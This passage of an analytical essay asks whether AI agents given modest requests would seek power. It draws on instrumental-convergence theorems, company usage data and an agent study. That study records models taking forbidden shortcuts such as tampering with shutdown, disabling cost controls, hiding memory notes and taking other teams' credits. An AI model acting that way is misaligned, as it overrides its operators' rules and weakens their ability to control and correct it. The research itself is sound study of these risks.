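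Gallow finds two other biases. Sia tends to preserve her current desires, because an agent with changed desires may later choose something she doesn't want. When she has three or more options, she is also somewhat more likely to choose an act that leaves less to chance, at least if her desires follow a normal distribution. The possible values of an act with a more certain outcome are more spread out, so that act is more often the best and also more often the worst. The effect is modest. In Gallow's illustration with three acts, the probabilities of choosing each are about 38%, 33% and 29%.

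He doesn't find a general bias towards survival or gathering resources. A bias towards more choices can even favour risking death. Suppose Sia can choose a safe option that ends the game, or play Russian roulette and face the same choice again if she survives. Playing leads to more possible choices later, so if Sia's desires are drawn at random and she commits to a plan in advance, she is much more likely to play. Resources could still give Sia more choices in particular situations, but that has to be shown case by case.

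Gallow grants the assumption of random desires for the sake of argument, but he thinks it is reasonable to object that an agent trained for a task is more likely to want to do that task than any other. In one of his examples, which is close to an ordinary request, Sia's only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible. Improving her own intelligence or hoarding resources would be irrational because it would delay the milk. The example works because Sia can already get the milk without doing either.

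### When more power predicts a choice

Tarsney also uses randomly drawn goals, but his results give more support to the claim that agents will seek power. He treats each position an agent could be in as a set of lotteries, which are the probability distributions over outcomes that the agent could bring about from there. If one position offers every lottery that another does and some extra ones, an agent with a random goal is more likely to choose it. If it gives the agent a better chance of success than the other position whatever the agent wants, the agent is almost certain to choose it, and would even accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to get there.

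Gallow had warned that claims like these can be true almost by definition, since gaining the ability to achieve one's goals without giving anything up is never a disadvantage. Tarsney replies that it is a substantive prediction to say agents will be willing to take risks for power. But he accepts that real choices rarely meet these conditions, because most actions open some possibilities and close off others.

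For the remaining cases, he proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what random agents will choose. An example with two positions and four outcomes shows why. In one position, the agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. In the other, it can give any one outcome a probability of one half and each of the others one sixth.

An agent that is easy to please, with three outcomes worth 1 and one worth 0, prefers the first position. There it can avoid the bad outcome and be certain of getting 1, while in the second position it expects only ⅚. An agent that is hard to please, with one outcome worth 1 and three worth 0, prefers the second position, where it expects ½ instead of ⅓. Shuffling values among outcomes doesn't determine how many agents are of each kind, so which position most agents prefer again depends on the distribution of goals.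 If an ordinary request has many acceptable outcomes, it resembles the goal of the easily pleased agent, for which being able to avoid a few failures is more useful than being able to achieve something rare.

Tarsney thinks power rankings are more predictive for an agent with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power, meaning it could bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Such power would help with almost any goal, and the differences between kinds of power would matter less. He thinks the rankings are less predictive in a world like the present one, where even the most powerful people are far from absolute power and pursuing it takes substantial resources and is risky.

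He makes two exceptions even for an agent that could get nearly absolute power. It may not be tempted if its prospects are already very good without more power, or if seeking it has very serious drawbacks. The modesty premise is in effect the claim that ordinary requests fall under the first exception. An agent with a 99.9% chance of correcting a letter properly can gain at most 0.1 percentage points from controlling everything else in the world. But if it cares only about the letter, it would still accept a smaller risk or sacrifice to get that gain.

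Tarsney's results describe what follows from near-total ignorance of an agent's goals. He doesn't claim that real agents' goals are close to random, and he says that future agents could have predictable values that make them disinclined to seek power.

### Systems that people can point at many targets

The theorems discussed so far concern agents that choose the best available action. Turner and Tadepalli show in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* that the counting argument also works for many other decision procedures, as long as they are retargetable. A procedure is retargetable if, whenever one of its settings leads to the smaller set of outcomes, relabelling that setting leads to the larger set.

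The setting doesn't have to be a reward function. In one of the paper's examples, the setting is a number from 1 to 6, and the procedure chooses death if the number is 1 and survival otherwise. This procedure is retargetable because swapping 1 for any other number changes its choice. A procedure that chooses death whatever its setting isn't retargetable, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

Turner and Tadepalli prove that having many possible relabellings can make the tendency stronger, a question Turner and colleagues had raised. If each setting that leads to the smaller set has n relabellings that lead to the larger one, and different settings never share a relabelling, then at least n times as many settings lead to the larger set. In the table above, each row that favours Off has two such relabellings, so four rows favour the larger set and two favour Off. Turner and Tadepalli's example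 assigns the same three numbers to death, a cherry and an apple in Pac-Man. At the start of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player can move down or take any of four other actions. A procedure that picks the action with the highest reward chooses one of the other four for at least four times as many settings as it chooses down. They show the same for a simple learner that tries out the actions before choosing.

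They argue that this matters because people must be able to direct a useful general-purpose agent to many different tasks. They speculate that more powerful training methods will make systems more retargetable, and so more inclined to seek power. An AI assistant seems highly retargetable, since its user can give it a new target by typing a different sentence.

But we can check this, because their theorem allows a limited set of permitted settings only if every relabelled setting is also in that set. Suppose the permitted settings are the requests that users make. In the earlier example, Lean was better than the better-equipped but slower Stocked for every ordinary request. If users make a thousand different requests and 999 are ordinary, each of the 999 would need its own partner among the requests for which Stocked is better, but there is only one such request. That request also isn't a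 relabelling of the others unless it happens to be worth the same as they are.

An assistant can therefore be extremely flexible without meeting the condition. Switching from a letter to a recipe to a spreadsheet isn't enough if the same modest resources suit all three. For the theorem to apply, each request that favours modest resources would have to be paired with its own realistic request that favours large ones. Whether such a pairing exists is an empirical question about what users ask for.

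### Goals that fit the training

A defender of the theorems can respond that user requests are the wrong goals to count, because training may give an agent goals that differ from its instructions. Thorstad describes an agent that researchers trained to open chests with keys. It also came to value collecting keys, and when keys were plentiful it collected them and ignored the chests. Wanting keys and wanting open chests had both led to good results in training, so the rewards didn't favor either goal.

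Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, therefore consider only goals that are compatible with training. This set is better than the set of all possible goals because it excludes goals that would have led to poor results during training. But swapping the values that a compatible goal assigns to situations that never came up in training can still produce another compatible goal. The counting argument can therefore apply to those situations, even if no user would ever request the resulting goal.

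This answers the objection that nobody would ask for the relabelled goals, but the goals compatible with training may not be equally likely. Training on bug fixes is compatible with wanting programs to work everywhere, and also with wanting them to work everywhere except in one building on Thursdays. A system is presumably much more likely to learn the first goal. Thorstad expects the range of likely mistakes to narrow as systems become more capable and train on more varied situations, and he points out that many examples of misdirected goals come from very simple systems. If he is right, counting compatible goals equally would overstate the risk. Equal counting could instead understate it if training tends to produce a goal that benefits from resources, as in the future Turner sketched.

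Turner came to doubt how relevant his results were to trained systems. A footnote in his paper with Tadepalli already cites his argument that trained networks don't necessarily try to maximize reward. Reward changes a network during training, but the network may not pursue reward in new situations. A theorem about the best policy for a reward function may therefore reveal little about a system trained with that function. In a January 2026 post, Turner wrote that arguments that AI will seek power need assumptions about AI psychology. If an agent adopts its users' requests as its goals, these arguments also need evidence about what users request.

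## What people ask AI systems to do

AI companies log what people ask and how their systems respond, and a few publish summaries. Most summaries sort requests by subject, which helps test the clustering premise. Testing the modesty premise requires figures that companies publish less often, such as how long an agent runs or how much text it processes per request.

### What people ask about

Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) found in *How People Use ChatGPT* that three topics account for nearly 80% of conversations with OpenAI's chatbot. *What ChatGPT Users Want*, a news summary of the study, gives the shares as 28.3% for practical guidance (such as tutoring and workout plans), 28.1% for writing and 21.3% for seeking information. Computer programming had a relatively small share. According to a summary on the website Empirical Economics of AI, the researchers drew 1.58 million messages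 at random from more than 1.1 million conversations held between May 2024 and June 2025, and used language models to classify them.

People make similar requests of Claude, Anthropic's assistant. In *Cadences*, the June edition of its Economic Index, Anthropic (2026) sorted conversations into more than 30 categories by what Claude produced. Explanations were the most common at 17%, followed by documents and reports at 15% and guidance at 11%. Apps, scripts and other technical work made up about a sixth. These figures cover ordinary chat and Cowork, a product for longer tasks, but exclude Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

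Both studies support the idea that requests cluster, but how strongly depends on how broad the categories are. "Writing", for example, includes both a condolence letter and a grant application. For an earlier edition of the index, *Learning curves*, Anthropic (2026) matched conversations sampled from one week in February to a catalogue of thousands of work tasks. The sample contained about one million conversations, according to The Decoder. The ten most common tasks made up 19% of conversations on Claude.ai, down from 24% in November 2025. PPC Land, a marketing news site, attributes part of the fall to coding work moving to other Anthropic products. A few tasks are therefore far more common than the rest, though about four in five conversations involve other tasks.

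Requests also vary with the time of day and the date. In *Cadences*, Anthropic found that people ask for recipes 2.3 times as often at 6 p.m. as on average. On April 14, the day before the US filing deadline, tax questions were eight times as common as on an average day in May. An agent that had to prepare before hearing its request would have a lot of evidence about what to expect, at least for ordinary requests.

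### Similar topics, different resources

Mathematics, translations and answers to simple questions are among the outputs that leave Claude the least room to make its own decisions. Most of the mathematics is presumably homework and calculations. But a request to prove a conjecture that mathematicians have failed to prove would also count as mathematics, and an agent could spend thousands of dollars on it.

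Finance has the same problem, since a heading such as "finance" would put someone asking how mortgages work next to someone asking an agent to trade for profit. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined a random sample of 998,481 tool calls, which are single actions such as running a program or sending a message, by agents running on Anthropic's API, the interface that other companies use to build on its models. One group of actions consisted of trading cryptocurrency for profit with little human direction. Claude rated this group an average of 7.7 out of 10 for autonomy and 2.2 for risk. Anthropic could not tell whether any of the trades were real. If they were, these users resemble the ones in the earlier example who ask an agent to make them money, and more capital could help with their requests.

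The number of tokens, the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes, is a more direct measure of the computing a request uses. In *Cadences*, Anthropic compared token use across work-related conversations. Conversations for building apps used more than three times as many tokens as the median conversation, and a typical explanation used about a fifth as many, so building an app took at least 15 times as many tokens as explaining something.

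More valuable work also tended to use more tokens. Conversations about tasks from the best-paid third of occupations used about twice as many tokens as those from the worst-paid third. There were large exceptions. For example, pharmacists earn nearly three times as much as statistical assistants, but conversations about pharmacists' tasks used about a twentieth as many tokens.

A fifteenfold difference affects the cost of answering, but Claude handled both kinds of request in the same everyday products. This fits the modesty premise for most requests, but it provides little evidence about the largest ones because the published range for each category stops at the 90th percentile.

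### How long agents work

Claude Code provides better evidence about the longest tasks, because Anthropic can follow its sessions from start to finish. Anthropic measured the length of each turn, which begins when Claude starts working and ends when Claude finishes or asks a question, or when the user interrupts. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but in early January 2026, one turn in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes.

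How long a task takes is only a rough guide to the resources it uses. A faster model finishes the same work sooner, and an agent that divides a job among several copies of itself uses more computing power in less time.

Counting actions avoids part of this problem. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by some 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A language model read each session and labelled it with the activity that best described its purpose. Fixing code accounted for 26% of sessions, building something new for 25%, running and deploying software for 17%, planning or exploring for 14%, data analysis and prose for 13%, and testing code or coordinating other agents for 5%. As a check, automatic records showed code changes in more than 90% of the sessions labelled as creating or changing code.

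Each user prompt led to about ten actions on average, such as reading a file or running a command. The number was far higher in some sessions.

| Average actions per prompt | Share of sessions |
|---|---|
| More than 100 | About 1 in 50 |
| More than 200 | About 1 in 270 |
| More than 500 | About 1 in 2,300 |

Doubling the threshold reduces the share of sessions above it to about a fifth. These figures show no sharp break between ordinary and ambitious requests, so any estimate of how many requests are ambitious depends on the chosen cutoff.

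The agent also does more per prompt for experts than for novices. In a typical session, a novice's prompt led to about five actions and 600 words of output, while an expert's led to 12 actions and 3,200 words. Anthropic found this gap within every kind of work and at every level of estimated value, so bigger tasks don't fully explain it, and two people who want similar results can use very different amounts of computing.

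In the sample of tool calls, agent use was still narrow in early 2026. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the calls, and no other field accounted for more than a few percentage points. Related work that Anthropic cites also fits the modesty premise. Yang and colleagues (2025) found that users of Perplexity, an AI search company, mostly gave it productivity and learning tasks. Pan and colleagues (2025) surveyed practitioners and found that agents in commercial use tend to be simple and work under human supervision.

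Ordinary requests sometimes require more access than the agent has. Anthropic found that when Claude Code stopped on its own, 12% of the stops were to ask for missing credentials or access. In those cases, the agent got what it needed to finish a programming task by asking its user.

Complex tasks also received less supervision. People had some involvement in 87% of tool calls for the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in 67% for highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. These figures are upper limits, because Claude classified the calls and sometimes reported human involvement where there was none.

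### Half a million lines in 11 days

In May 2026, the programmer Jarred Sumner had Claude translate Bun, a popular tool for running JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig to Rust, which rules out many of the memory errors that kept making Bun crash. Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig, not counting comments, and the port took 11 days. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) estimated that a small team working by hand would have needed a full year, during which it could not have fixed bugs or added features.

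Sumner spent about three hours working out translation rules with Claude. He then had agents determine how long each piece of data needed to stay in memory, and tried the process on three files before starting on all 1,448. One copy of Claude translated each file, at least two others looked for mistakes, and another made the corrections. The copies soon began to undo each other's work. Sumner didn't have enough disk space to give every copy its own version of the code, so he divided 64 of them among four versions and banned the commands that were causing trouble. At its peak, Claude wrote about 1,300 lines a minute.

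None of this code worked at first. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, writing it took about two days, and fixing about 1,600 compiler errors took another 12 hours. Claude then had to make the code pass Bun's existing tests, which contain about a million checks.

The port used 690 million output tokens and would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices, according to figures quoted by the programmer Willison (2026). At roughly three-quarters of a word per token, that equals the output of about 200,000 average Claude Code turns.

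Few users could have made this request. Anthropic, which makes Claude, had acquired Bun in December 2025, so Sumner was an Anthropic employee. He had access to a model the company had not yet released, and Willison points out that Anthropic's employees don't pay for their tokens.

The port was an ambitious request in the sense used here, because it went much better with far more computing than an ordinary request needs. The extra computing mainly made the work faster. If 64 copies took two days to write the code, one copy working at the same pace would have taken about four months. Sumner and his employer supplied these resources, so Claude did not have to acquire any. Sumner spent most of the 11 days monitoring the work.

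### Budgets for unsolved problems

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, has measured how larger budgets affect AI performance on some very hard tasks. The tasks came from a test, so they don't show what users ask for. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes 68 unsolved problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who maintains a catalogue of Erdős's problems, chose them for their difficulty and significance. A model had to prove or disprove each statement in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check the proof.

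Five models each got one attempt per problem, with limits of $300 and 72 hours of working time. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, one for $218 in 15 hours and the other for $247 in 16 hours. The other four models solved none. Every failed attempt ran out of budget.

Epoch AI then made more attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and different agent setups. Astra solved three more problems, and each successful attempt cost between $363 and $1,384. Including failed attempts, the five solutions cost more than $220,000 in computing, about 11 times as much as Astra's original run. Another 172 attempts, covering most of the remaining problems, produced no solutions.

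The problems all looked ambitious, but extra money helped with some much more than others. Astra solved one of them in all six attempts, once for only $47, so a larger budget would have added almost nothing. The three later solutions all cost more than the original limit, which suggests that extra money helped, although repeated attempts and changes to the setup may have helped too. On most of the other problems, additional spending achieved nothing.

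Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) records that people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by October 29. Many of the solutions came from OpenAI, which released more than 700 proofs at once that month. Astra had failed to solve at least 12 of the 17 in Epoch AI's attempts. A better model, more computing power or both could explain the difference.

### How requests are changing

The share of ChatGPT messages unrelated to work rose from 53% in June 2024 to more than 70% a year later. Requests for information grew from 14% to 24% of messages, while writing declined from 36%, according to a summary by the United Nations University. Requests such as looking up a recipe require few resources, so this trend favours the modesty premise.

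Use of Claude Code has moved in the other direction. Between October 2025 and April 2026, the share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%. The share spent running and deploying software rose from 14% to 21%, and the share spent on data analysis and writing rose from about 10% to 20%. Anthropic also estimated what each session's work would cost on a freelance marketplace and found the average rose by 27%. It considers these estimates coarse and uses them mainly for comparisons over time.

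The longest turns changed much more than typical ones. In the Anthropic study of autonomy, the 99.9th percentile of turn length rose from under 25 minutes in late September to over 45 minutes in early January, while nearly every percentile below the 99th stayed about the same. The increase was smooth across model releases, so Anthropic concludes that better models can't be the whole explanation. It suggests that experienced users were coming to trust the agent with more ambitious tasks.

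The longest turns then became somewhat shorter, as the number of Claude Code users doubled between January and mid-February. This doesn't necessarily mean that people made fewer ambitious requests. Suppose one turn in a thousand lasts more than 45 minutes, and new users then double the total number of turns by adding only short ones. Now one turn in two thousand lasts that long, so the 99.9th percentile falls even though the number of long turns hasn't changed. Ambitious requests could likewise become a smaller share of all requests while their number grows.

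Anthropic's staff may give some idea of where heavy use leads. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, report that by August, the agents employees worked with interactively logged six hours for every hour the employees worked. Human attention had become the bottleneck. Even for employees in non-technical jobs, reading everything their agents wrote would take half the work week. Where human attention is the bottleneck, an agent with more computing power may produce more work but not much more that anyone can use. But Anthropic is a very unusual workplace, and its employees could respond by checking less of their agents' work.

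### What usage data leave out

Logs contain only the requests that people make under current prices and rules. Few people would spend $165,000 on one request, and a subscription with a usage limit would stop them well before they spent that much. Companies also refuse some requests, and a user who expects a refusal may never ask. Prices, usage limits and refusals exclude ambitious requests more often than ordinary ones, so demand for ambitious work is probably higher than the logs show.

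People also ask only for what they think a system can do. Sumner had ruled out rewriting Bun because it would have meant a year without visible improvements for users, and he had planned to enforce stricter coding rules instead. He tried the port when a new model became available, though at first he did not expect it to work. A log of requests from a year earlier would not have included the port, even though he would have welcomed the result.

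This makes current requests a poor guide to what people will ask of more capable systems. Anthropic compares its figures with a test by the research organisation METR, in which Claude Opus 4.5 completed about half of the tasks that take a person nearly five hours. In Anthropic's usage data, the 99.9th percentile turn lasted about 42 minutes. The two figures are not directly comparable, because METR's is how long a person would take and Anthropic's is how long the agent ran. Anthropic nevertheless concludes that people give its models less independence than they could handle. If so, requests could become more ambitious even without further progress in AI. Bostrom's argument also concerns systems far more capable than Opus 4.5.

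The published figures may not include very rare requests, because Anthropic leaves out groups of tasks that only a few customers perform, partly to protect privacy. For example, if a single laboratory were using an agent to look for a treatment for a rare disease, its work could be missing. The reply to the objection relies on requests like this. The study of coding sessions also leaves out automated use, in which a program rather than a person calls Claude Code. Anthropic says this is a substantial share of activity.

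The share of requests that count as ambitious also depends on the unit being counted. Chatterji and colleagues sampled messages, the Economic Index uses conversations, and the study of autonomy uses turns and tool calls. Suppose 99 requests take one action each and another takes 901. The long request makes up 1% of requests but about 90% of actions. Sampling tool calls therefore gives long jobs extra weight, as Anthropic acknowledges. Sampling conversations gives a port like Bun's the same weight as a question about mortgages.

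Counts of requests don't measure how much each one is worth. The best substitutes are Anthropic's freelance prices and, in the Economic Index, the hourly wage of people who do similar work. Both estimate the cost of hiring someone, not what the work is worth to the user. An answer to a medical question could be worth far more to the person asking than the few minutes of a doctor's time it would take, and a user could throw away unread a report that would be expensive to hire someone to write.

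The modesty premise concerns what extra resources would add, so even a perfect record of value would not settle it. A log shows only what the agent used. If Claude spends 45 seconds correcting a function, the result may be as good as it can be, or another hour of testing might have found a serious bug. In the example of Lean and Stocked, usage data can help estimate p, the share of requests that are ambitious, but can't supply v, the value of fulfilling an ambitious request, or g, the small improvement that a data centre might make to an ordinary result. To estimate g, someone would have to give agents the same ordinary requests with different amounts of resources and compare the results.

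## Whether a modest request needs only modest resources

How much an agent would gain from extra resources depends partly on how it turns the user's words into a goal, and usage logs don't record that step.

Many ordinary requests look safe because they are satiable, meaning that past some point there is nothing more to gain. Unlike a request for as many paperclips as possible, a request for ten is satiable, at least if the agent can be sure that it has made them.

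### Three readings of "book me a flight"

Suppose a user asks an agent to book a flight to Lisbon on Friday. The agent could find a suitable flight, pay, see the confirmation page and treat the job as finished. A laptop is enough for this, so a data centre wouldn't help.

The agent could instead choose whichever plan is most likely to get the user a valid seat on Friday, valuing that outcome at 1 and any other at 0. The confirmation page leaves a little doubt, because the airline could lose the record or the agent could have misread the date. If the agent's chance of success is 0.99 with the resources it has and 0.999 with far more money and computing power, the resource gain is 0.009.

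Or the agent could try to get the best possible flight. If that means the best of the 60 flights on sale, the goal is still satiable, because the agent can compare all 60. If it means the best flight the agent could bring about, a private jet would beat all 60, and a private jet from a new runway near the user's house would be better still. Under this second interpretation, the same four-word request is ambitious in the sense used here.

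On the second reading, the agent has no incentive to acquire more resources if the drawbacks outweigh a 0.009 gain in its chance of success. Suppose an agent that tries to take over a data centre has a 1% risk of being switched off before it books the flight. Its chance of success is then 0.99 × 0.999, or about 0.989, which is lower than the 0.99 it would have with a laptop. The takeover is the better plan if the risk is below about 0.9%.

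An agent that cares only about the booking, though, has no reason to avoid an action unless it makes the booking less likely. It wouldn't care that the data centre belongs to someone else unless the owner might interfere. The user has other concerns. If the trip is worth $1,000 to them, an extra 0.009 chance of success is worth $9, so they would not want the agent to spend $10 on it, let alone steal anything. The more of these concerns an agent shares, the sooner it has reason to stop acquiring resources.

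Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, an article in an online reference work on AI alignment, makes a related point with a plane ticket. You could get to San Francisco by paying the writer $20,000 for a ticket, but you could also pay someone else $400. An option that helps with a goal is worth choosing only if it is better than the alternatives, and it is hard to find a better way to book most flights than with a laptop and a credit card.

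### Why an agent might keep going

Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* that even self-limiting goals can lead an agent to gather resources without end. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group guide to the book, summarises his example of an agent whose only goal is to make ten paperclips. Once it appears to have made them, the agent always values becoming more certain that there are ten over stopping. Bostrom's earlier statement of instrumental convergence already allowed for this, because he defined convergent values as things that raise the *chances* of achieving a goal, which includes raising them from 0.99 to 0.999.

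Minsky's machine, which turns the planet into computing hardware to prove a conjecture, also has a satiable goal, since one proof is enough. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) traces the example to Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's artificial intelligence textbook. The machine needs the hardware to have much chance of success, whereas the paperclip agent has already reached its goal with few resources and is using more only to reduce the remaining doubt. A satiable goal can still take enormous resources to reach, as Epoch AI found with the Erdős problems.

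Checking a booking gathers information. Tarsney connects the value of information to a theorem by the statistician I. J. Good, which says that free information never has negative value for an agent that maximises expected value. If another check really is free, such an agent has no reason to refuse it. But information helps only if the agent can still act on it. If the agent discovers a failed booking only after the plane has left, it can no longer get the user on that flight.

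A deadline can remove an agent's reason to gather resources after finishing a task. Gallow's milk-fetching agent has no reason to hoard resources before fetching the milk, but it might do so afterwards if it still cares whether the carton it delivered was really milk and could go back for another. If the request is to fetch milk in the next ten minutes, the agent has nothing left to do once that time is up. Bostrom's argument for self-preservation is similarly limited, since it concerns goals that extend some way into the future.

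The gains from extra certainty also shrink quickly. Reducing the chance of failure from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 raises the chance of success by 0.009. The next tenfold reduction adds 0.0009, and the one after that adds 0.00009. All the reductions together can't add more than 0.01, the chance of failure the agent started with. If each round of precautions has a 1 in 10,000 chance of disturbing the booking, the agent should stop after two rounds. For the agent to keep gathering resources forever, the downsides of each round would have to be zero or shrink as fast as the gains.

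A modest request might still lead to unlimited resource use if the agent is so powerful that nobody can interfere with it. Arbital's article describes a superintelligence that wants to keep a button pressed and can add another 9 to a probability of 0.999… by using up one more star. It gives up nothing it values by using the star, because it cares only about the button. If there is always a slightly better plan that uses one more joule of energy, the agent will use every joule it can get. An agent that books flights through other companies' websites is in a very different position, because those companies can interfere with it. *Superintelligence 12* points out that short time horizons and goals that take few resources to fulfil make investing in infrastructure less attractive than working directly on the problem.

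### A model in which taking resources costs nothing

Benson-Tilsen and Soares wanted to formalize the argument that AI agents will seek resources. Their model divides the universe into regions, one of which could be the region where people live. What the agent can do in each region depends on the resources it puts there, which can include matter, energy and technology. The agent assigns a value to the final state of each region, adds up these values and chooses the plan with the highest total. If it gives every possible state of a region the same value, it is indifferent to that region.

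The theorems rely on what Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a "cheap lunch", a series of actions in a region that may need resources to start but preserves all of them and produces more. Their example is solar panels, which take energy to build but later generate more than that.

Suppose an agent is indifferent to a region and can gain resources there without using anything its best plan needs elsewhere. By the first theorem, at least one of its best plans takes resources from that region, so indifference doesn't guarantee that the agent will leave the region alone. By the second, if those resources would let the agent do better elsewhere than it could without them, every best plan takes them. The third theorem extends this result to an agent that cares about the region, provided the gain elsewhere is greater than the most it could lose there.

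In the flight example, the chance of a valid booking is the value of one region, and the data centre is in another. If the agent is indifferent to the data centre and can take it without permanent loss, every best plan takes it, because that raises the chance of a valid booking from 0.99 to 0.999. But if the agent gives some weight to the owner's interests, so that taking the data centre lowers the plan's value by 0.02, the third theorem no longer applies and the agent does better to leave the data centre alone. The booking can improve by at most 0.01, so even slight concern for the owner is enough. The same concern would not outweigh a possible gain of thousands.

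The model therefore leaves out most of what an agent would give up to acquire resources. By definition, a cheap lunch causes no permanent loss of resources, and delay doesn't matter because only the final state has value. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge the possible argument that an AI would leave people alone because their resources weren't worth the effort of taking. They find this implausible, since each square metre of land receives roughly ten million joules of sunlight a day. That is a reason to think a powerful agent could gain more energy than it spent, but not that the extra energy would help it book a flight.

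Their worked example shows the same gap. An agent wants as many bits as possible to be 1 in the regions it cares about. It can burn a bit in a region it doesn't care about to get a unit of energy, then use that energy to turn a 0 into a 1 elsewhere. Every best plan burns all the bits in the neglected region, or all but one, as long as the other regions contain at least that many 0s. This result requires a goal large enough to use the energy. If the neglected region has 1,000 bits and the others contain only one 0, the agent can burn a single bit, achieve its goal perfectly and leave the other 999. The example has no uncertainty, so the agent has no reason to burn a second bit to make sure.

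Benson-Tilsen and Soares say their model concerns agents that try to maximise something, and suggest that designers could avoid the problem by building agents that don't.

### Tasks that have an end

Eliezer Yudkowsky developed one version of this idea. Arbital's *Task (AI goal)* defines a task as a goal that an AI can satisfy as fully as possible by acting on a limited region of space, for a limited time and with limited effort.

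The effort condition is the hardest to meet. In Disney's version of the sorcerer's apprentice, Mickey Mouse orders a broomstick to fill a cauldron, and it keeps pouring until the workshop floods. Suppose the broomstick's goal is worth 1 if the cauldron is at least 90% full by 1 p.m. and 0 otherwise. Although this goal concerns one cauldron, has a deadline and seems easy to achieve, a broomstick that maximises expected value would still keep pouring. It can never be completely sure that the cauldron is full, because its camera or memory could be faulty, so another bucket always makes success slightly more likely.

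Arbital's solution keeps the goal but changes how the agent chooses a plan. The broomstick accepts any plan with at least a 95% chance of filling the cauldron. A higher chance does not count as better, so the broomstick has no reason to fetch another bucket. The same rule makes the first reading of the flight request precise. The plan with a 99% chance of success already passes the 95% threshold, so the agent gains nothing by acquiring a data centre.

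However, the threshold doesn't rule out waste. Flooding the workshop also fills the cauldron with at least 95% probability, and a broomstick that destroyed the world just after the deadline would still have met its target. Part of the agent could also have an unlimited goal, such as making the agent's memory as efficient as possible. The Arbital article therefore predicts that an agent will take only the minimum it needs if it has both a bounded goal and a penalty for side effects. Most goals lack this combination, according to the article, so designers would have to build it in deliberately. But the share of possible goals that lack it is weak evidence about what developers will build, as with the theorems about relabelled goals.

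A commenter on *Superintelligence 12* proposed including limits in the request, so that the AI would be told to make ten paperclips and then do nothing, without killing anyone or otherwise stopping the world from going on as usual. The commenter argued that an AI that couldn't understand those restrictions probably couldn't understand "make ten paperclips" either. Real requests imply many such restrictions. Someone who asks for a flight expects the agent to use their card, not a stranger's, and to leave other passengers' bookings alone.

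Bostrom answers a similar objection by arguing that a superintelligent AI would know what people meant but would still pursue the goal it actually had. So an assistant has to understand a request's unstated restrictions, which is largely a matter of competence, and also treat them as part of its goal, which depends on training. An agent that treats them this way will rarely break them for a slightly safer booking.

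### Satisficers and the plans they accept

The economist Herbert Simon used the word "satisfice" to mean accepting an option that is good enough instead of looking for the best one. The broomstick with the 95% threshold and an agent that books a flight and stops are both satisficers. Benson-Tilsen and Soares find this kind of design promising but warn that it may not be safe, because one reliable way to meet a threshold is to build a powerful second agent to do the job.

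Turner went further and argued that satisficers also tend to seek power. His satisficer chooses at random among all the plans that are good enough. For example, a robot can go left to get a cherry, or right to get either a banana or an apple. If all three fruits are good enough, it picks the cherry one time in three. If only one is good enough, that fruit is the cherry in one of the three possible cases. Either way, the robot goes right twice as often as left, even though it isn't looking for the best fruit.

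Suppose an agent can think of 100 plans that would book the flight with at least 95% probability, and 90 of them begin by getting more computing power than the job needs. If the agent chooses among them at random, it will get the extra computing power nine times in ten. It gains nothing by doing so, but it has no reason to avoid it either.

This result depends heavily on the random choice. An agent that takes the first adequate plan it finds will probably book the flight through an airline's website, since that is the obvious place to start, and so will an agent that takes the cheapest adequate plan. Turner's argument applies to rules that consider only how well each plan is expected to do, and both agents also use other information. His claim about "most" goals also counts relabelled goals, so it has the weakness already described.

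A satisficer has a reason to seek resources if its ordinary plans fall below its threshold for success. If the airline's website is down and every permitted plan has only a 60% chance of success, an agent that requires 95% will reject them all. The only plans left might involve a borrowed password or someone else's money. In that case, whether the agent can accept failure matters more than how modest the request is.

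### Office tasks with a forbidden shortcut

Today's AI agents are not clearly maximisers or satisficers, so it is useful to see what they do when they could finish a small task by breaking a rule. In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) gave ten language models seven tasks of the kind a remote office assistant might receive. Each model worked in a simulated computer system with files, logs, policies and tools. Every task had an official procedure and a shortcut that the prompt never mentioned.

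| Task | Shortcut | What the shortcut provides |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent a cloud service from running over budget | Move credits from another team without approval | Money |
| Submit a training job before a deadline | Use an account with a higher quota | Computing power |
| Save a training run before cost controls end it | Disable the controls | More running time |
| Finish an analysis before a machine shuts down | Tamper with the shutdown | More running time |
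| Resolve support tickets and hand over at the end of a shift | Hide notes for future sessions | Memory |
| Continue a software release during maintenance | Override the maintenance controls | A way past a rule |
| Validate an audit report | Transfer tokens into a restricted reserve | A way past a rule |

The researchers ran each task in eight variants, three times per model, for 1,680 runs in total. Automatic checks of the simulated system recorded whether the agent had taken the shortcut, so the results didn't depend on the agent's own account. They counted 86 shortcuts (5.1% of runs), including two they added after reading the transcripts.

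The variants give a better idea of the causes. Each row below covers 210 runs, with rates calculated from the baseline and differences that Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues report.

| Variant | Shortcut rate |
|---|---|
| Baseline: shortcut forbidden, official procedure works | 1.9% |
| As baseline, but success is described as critical | 1.9% |
| Policy on the shortcut is vague | 6.7% |
| Shortcut permitted and useful | 8.1% |
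| Shortcut permitted but useless | 0.5% |
| Shortcut forbidden, official procedure blocked | 17.6% |

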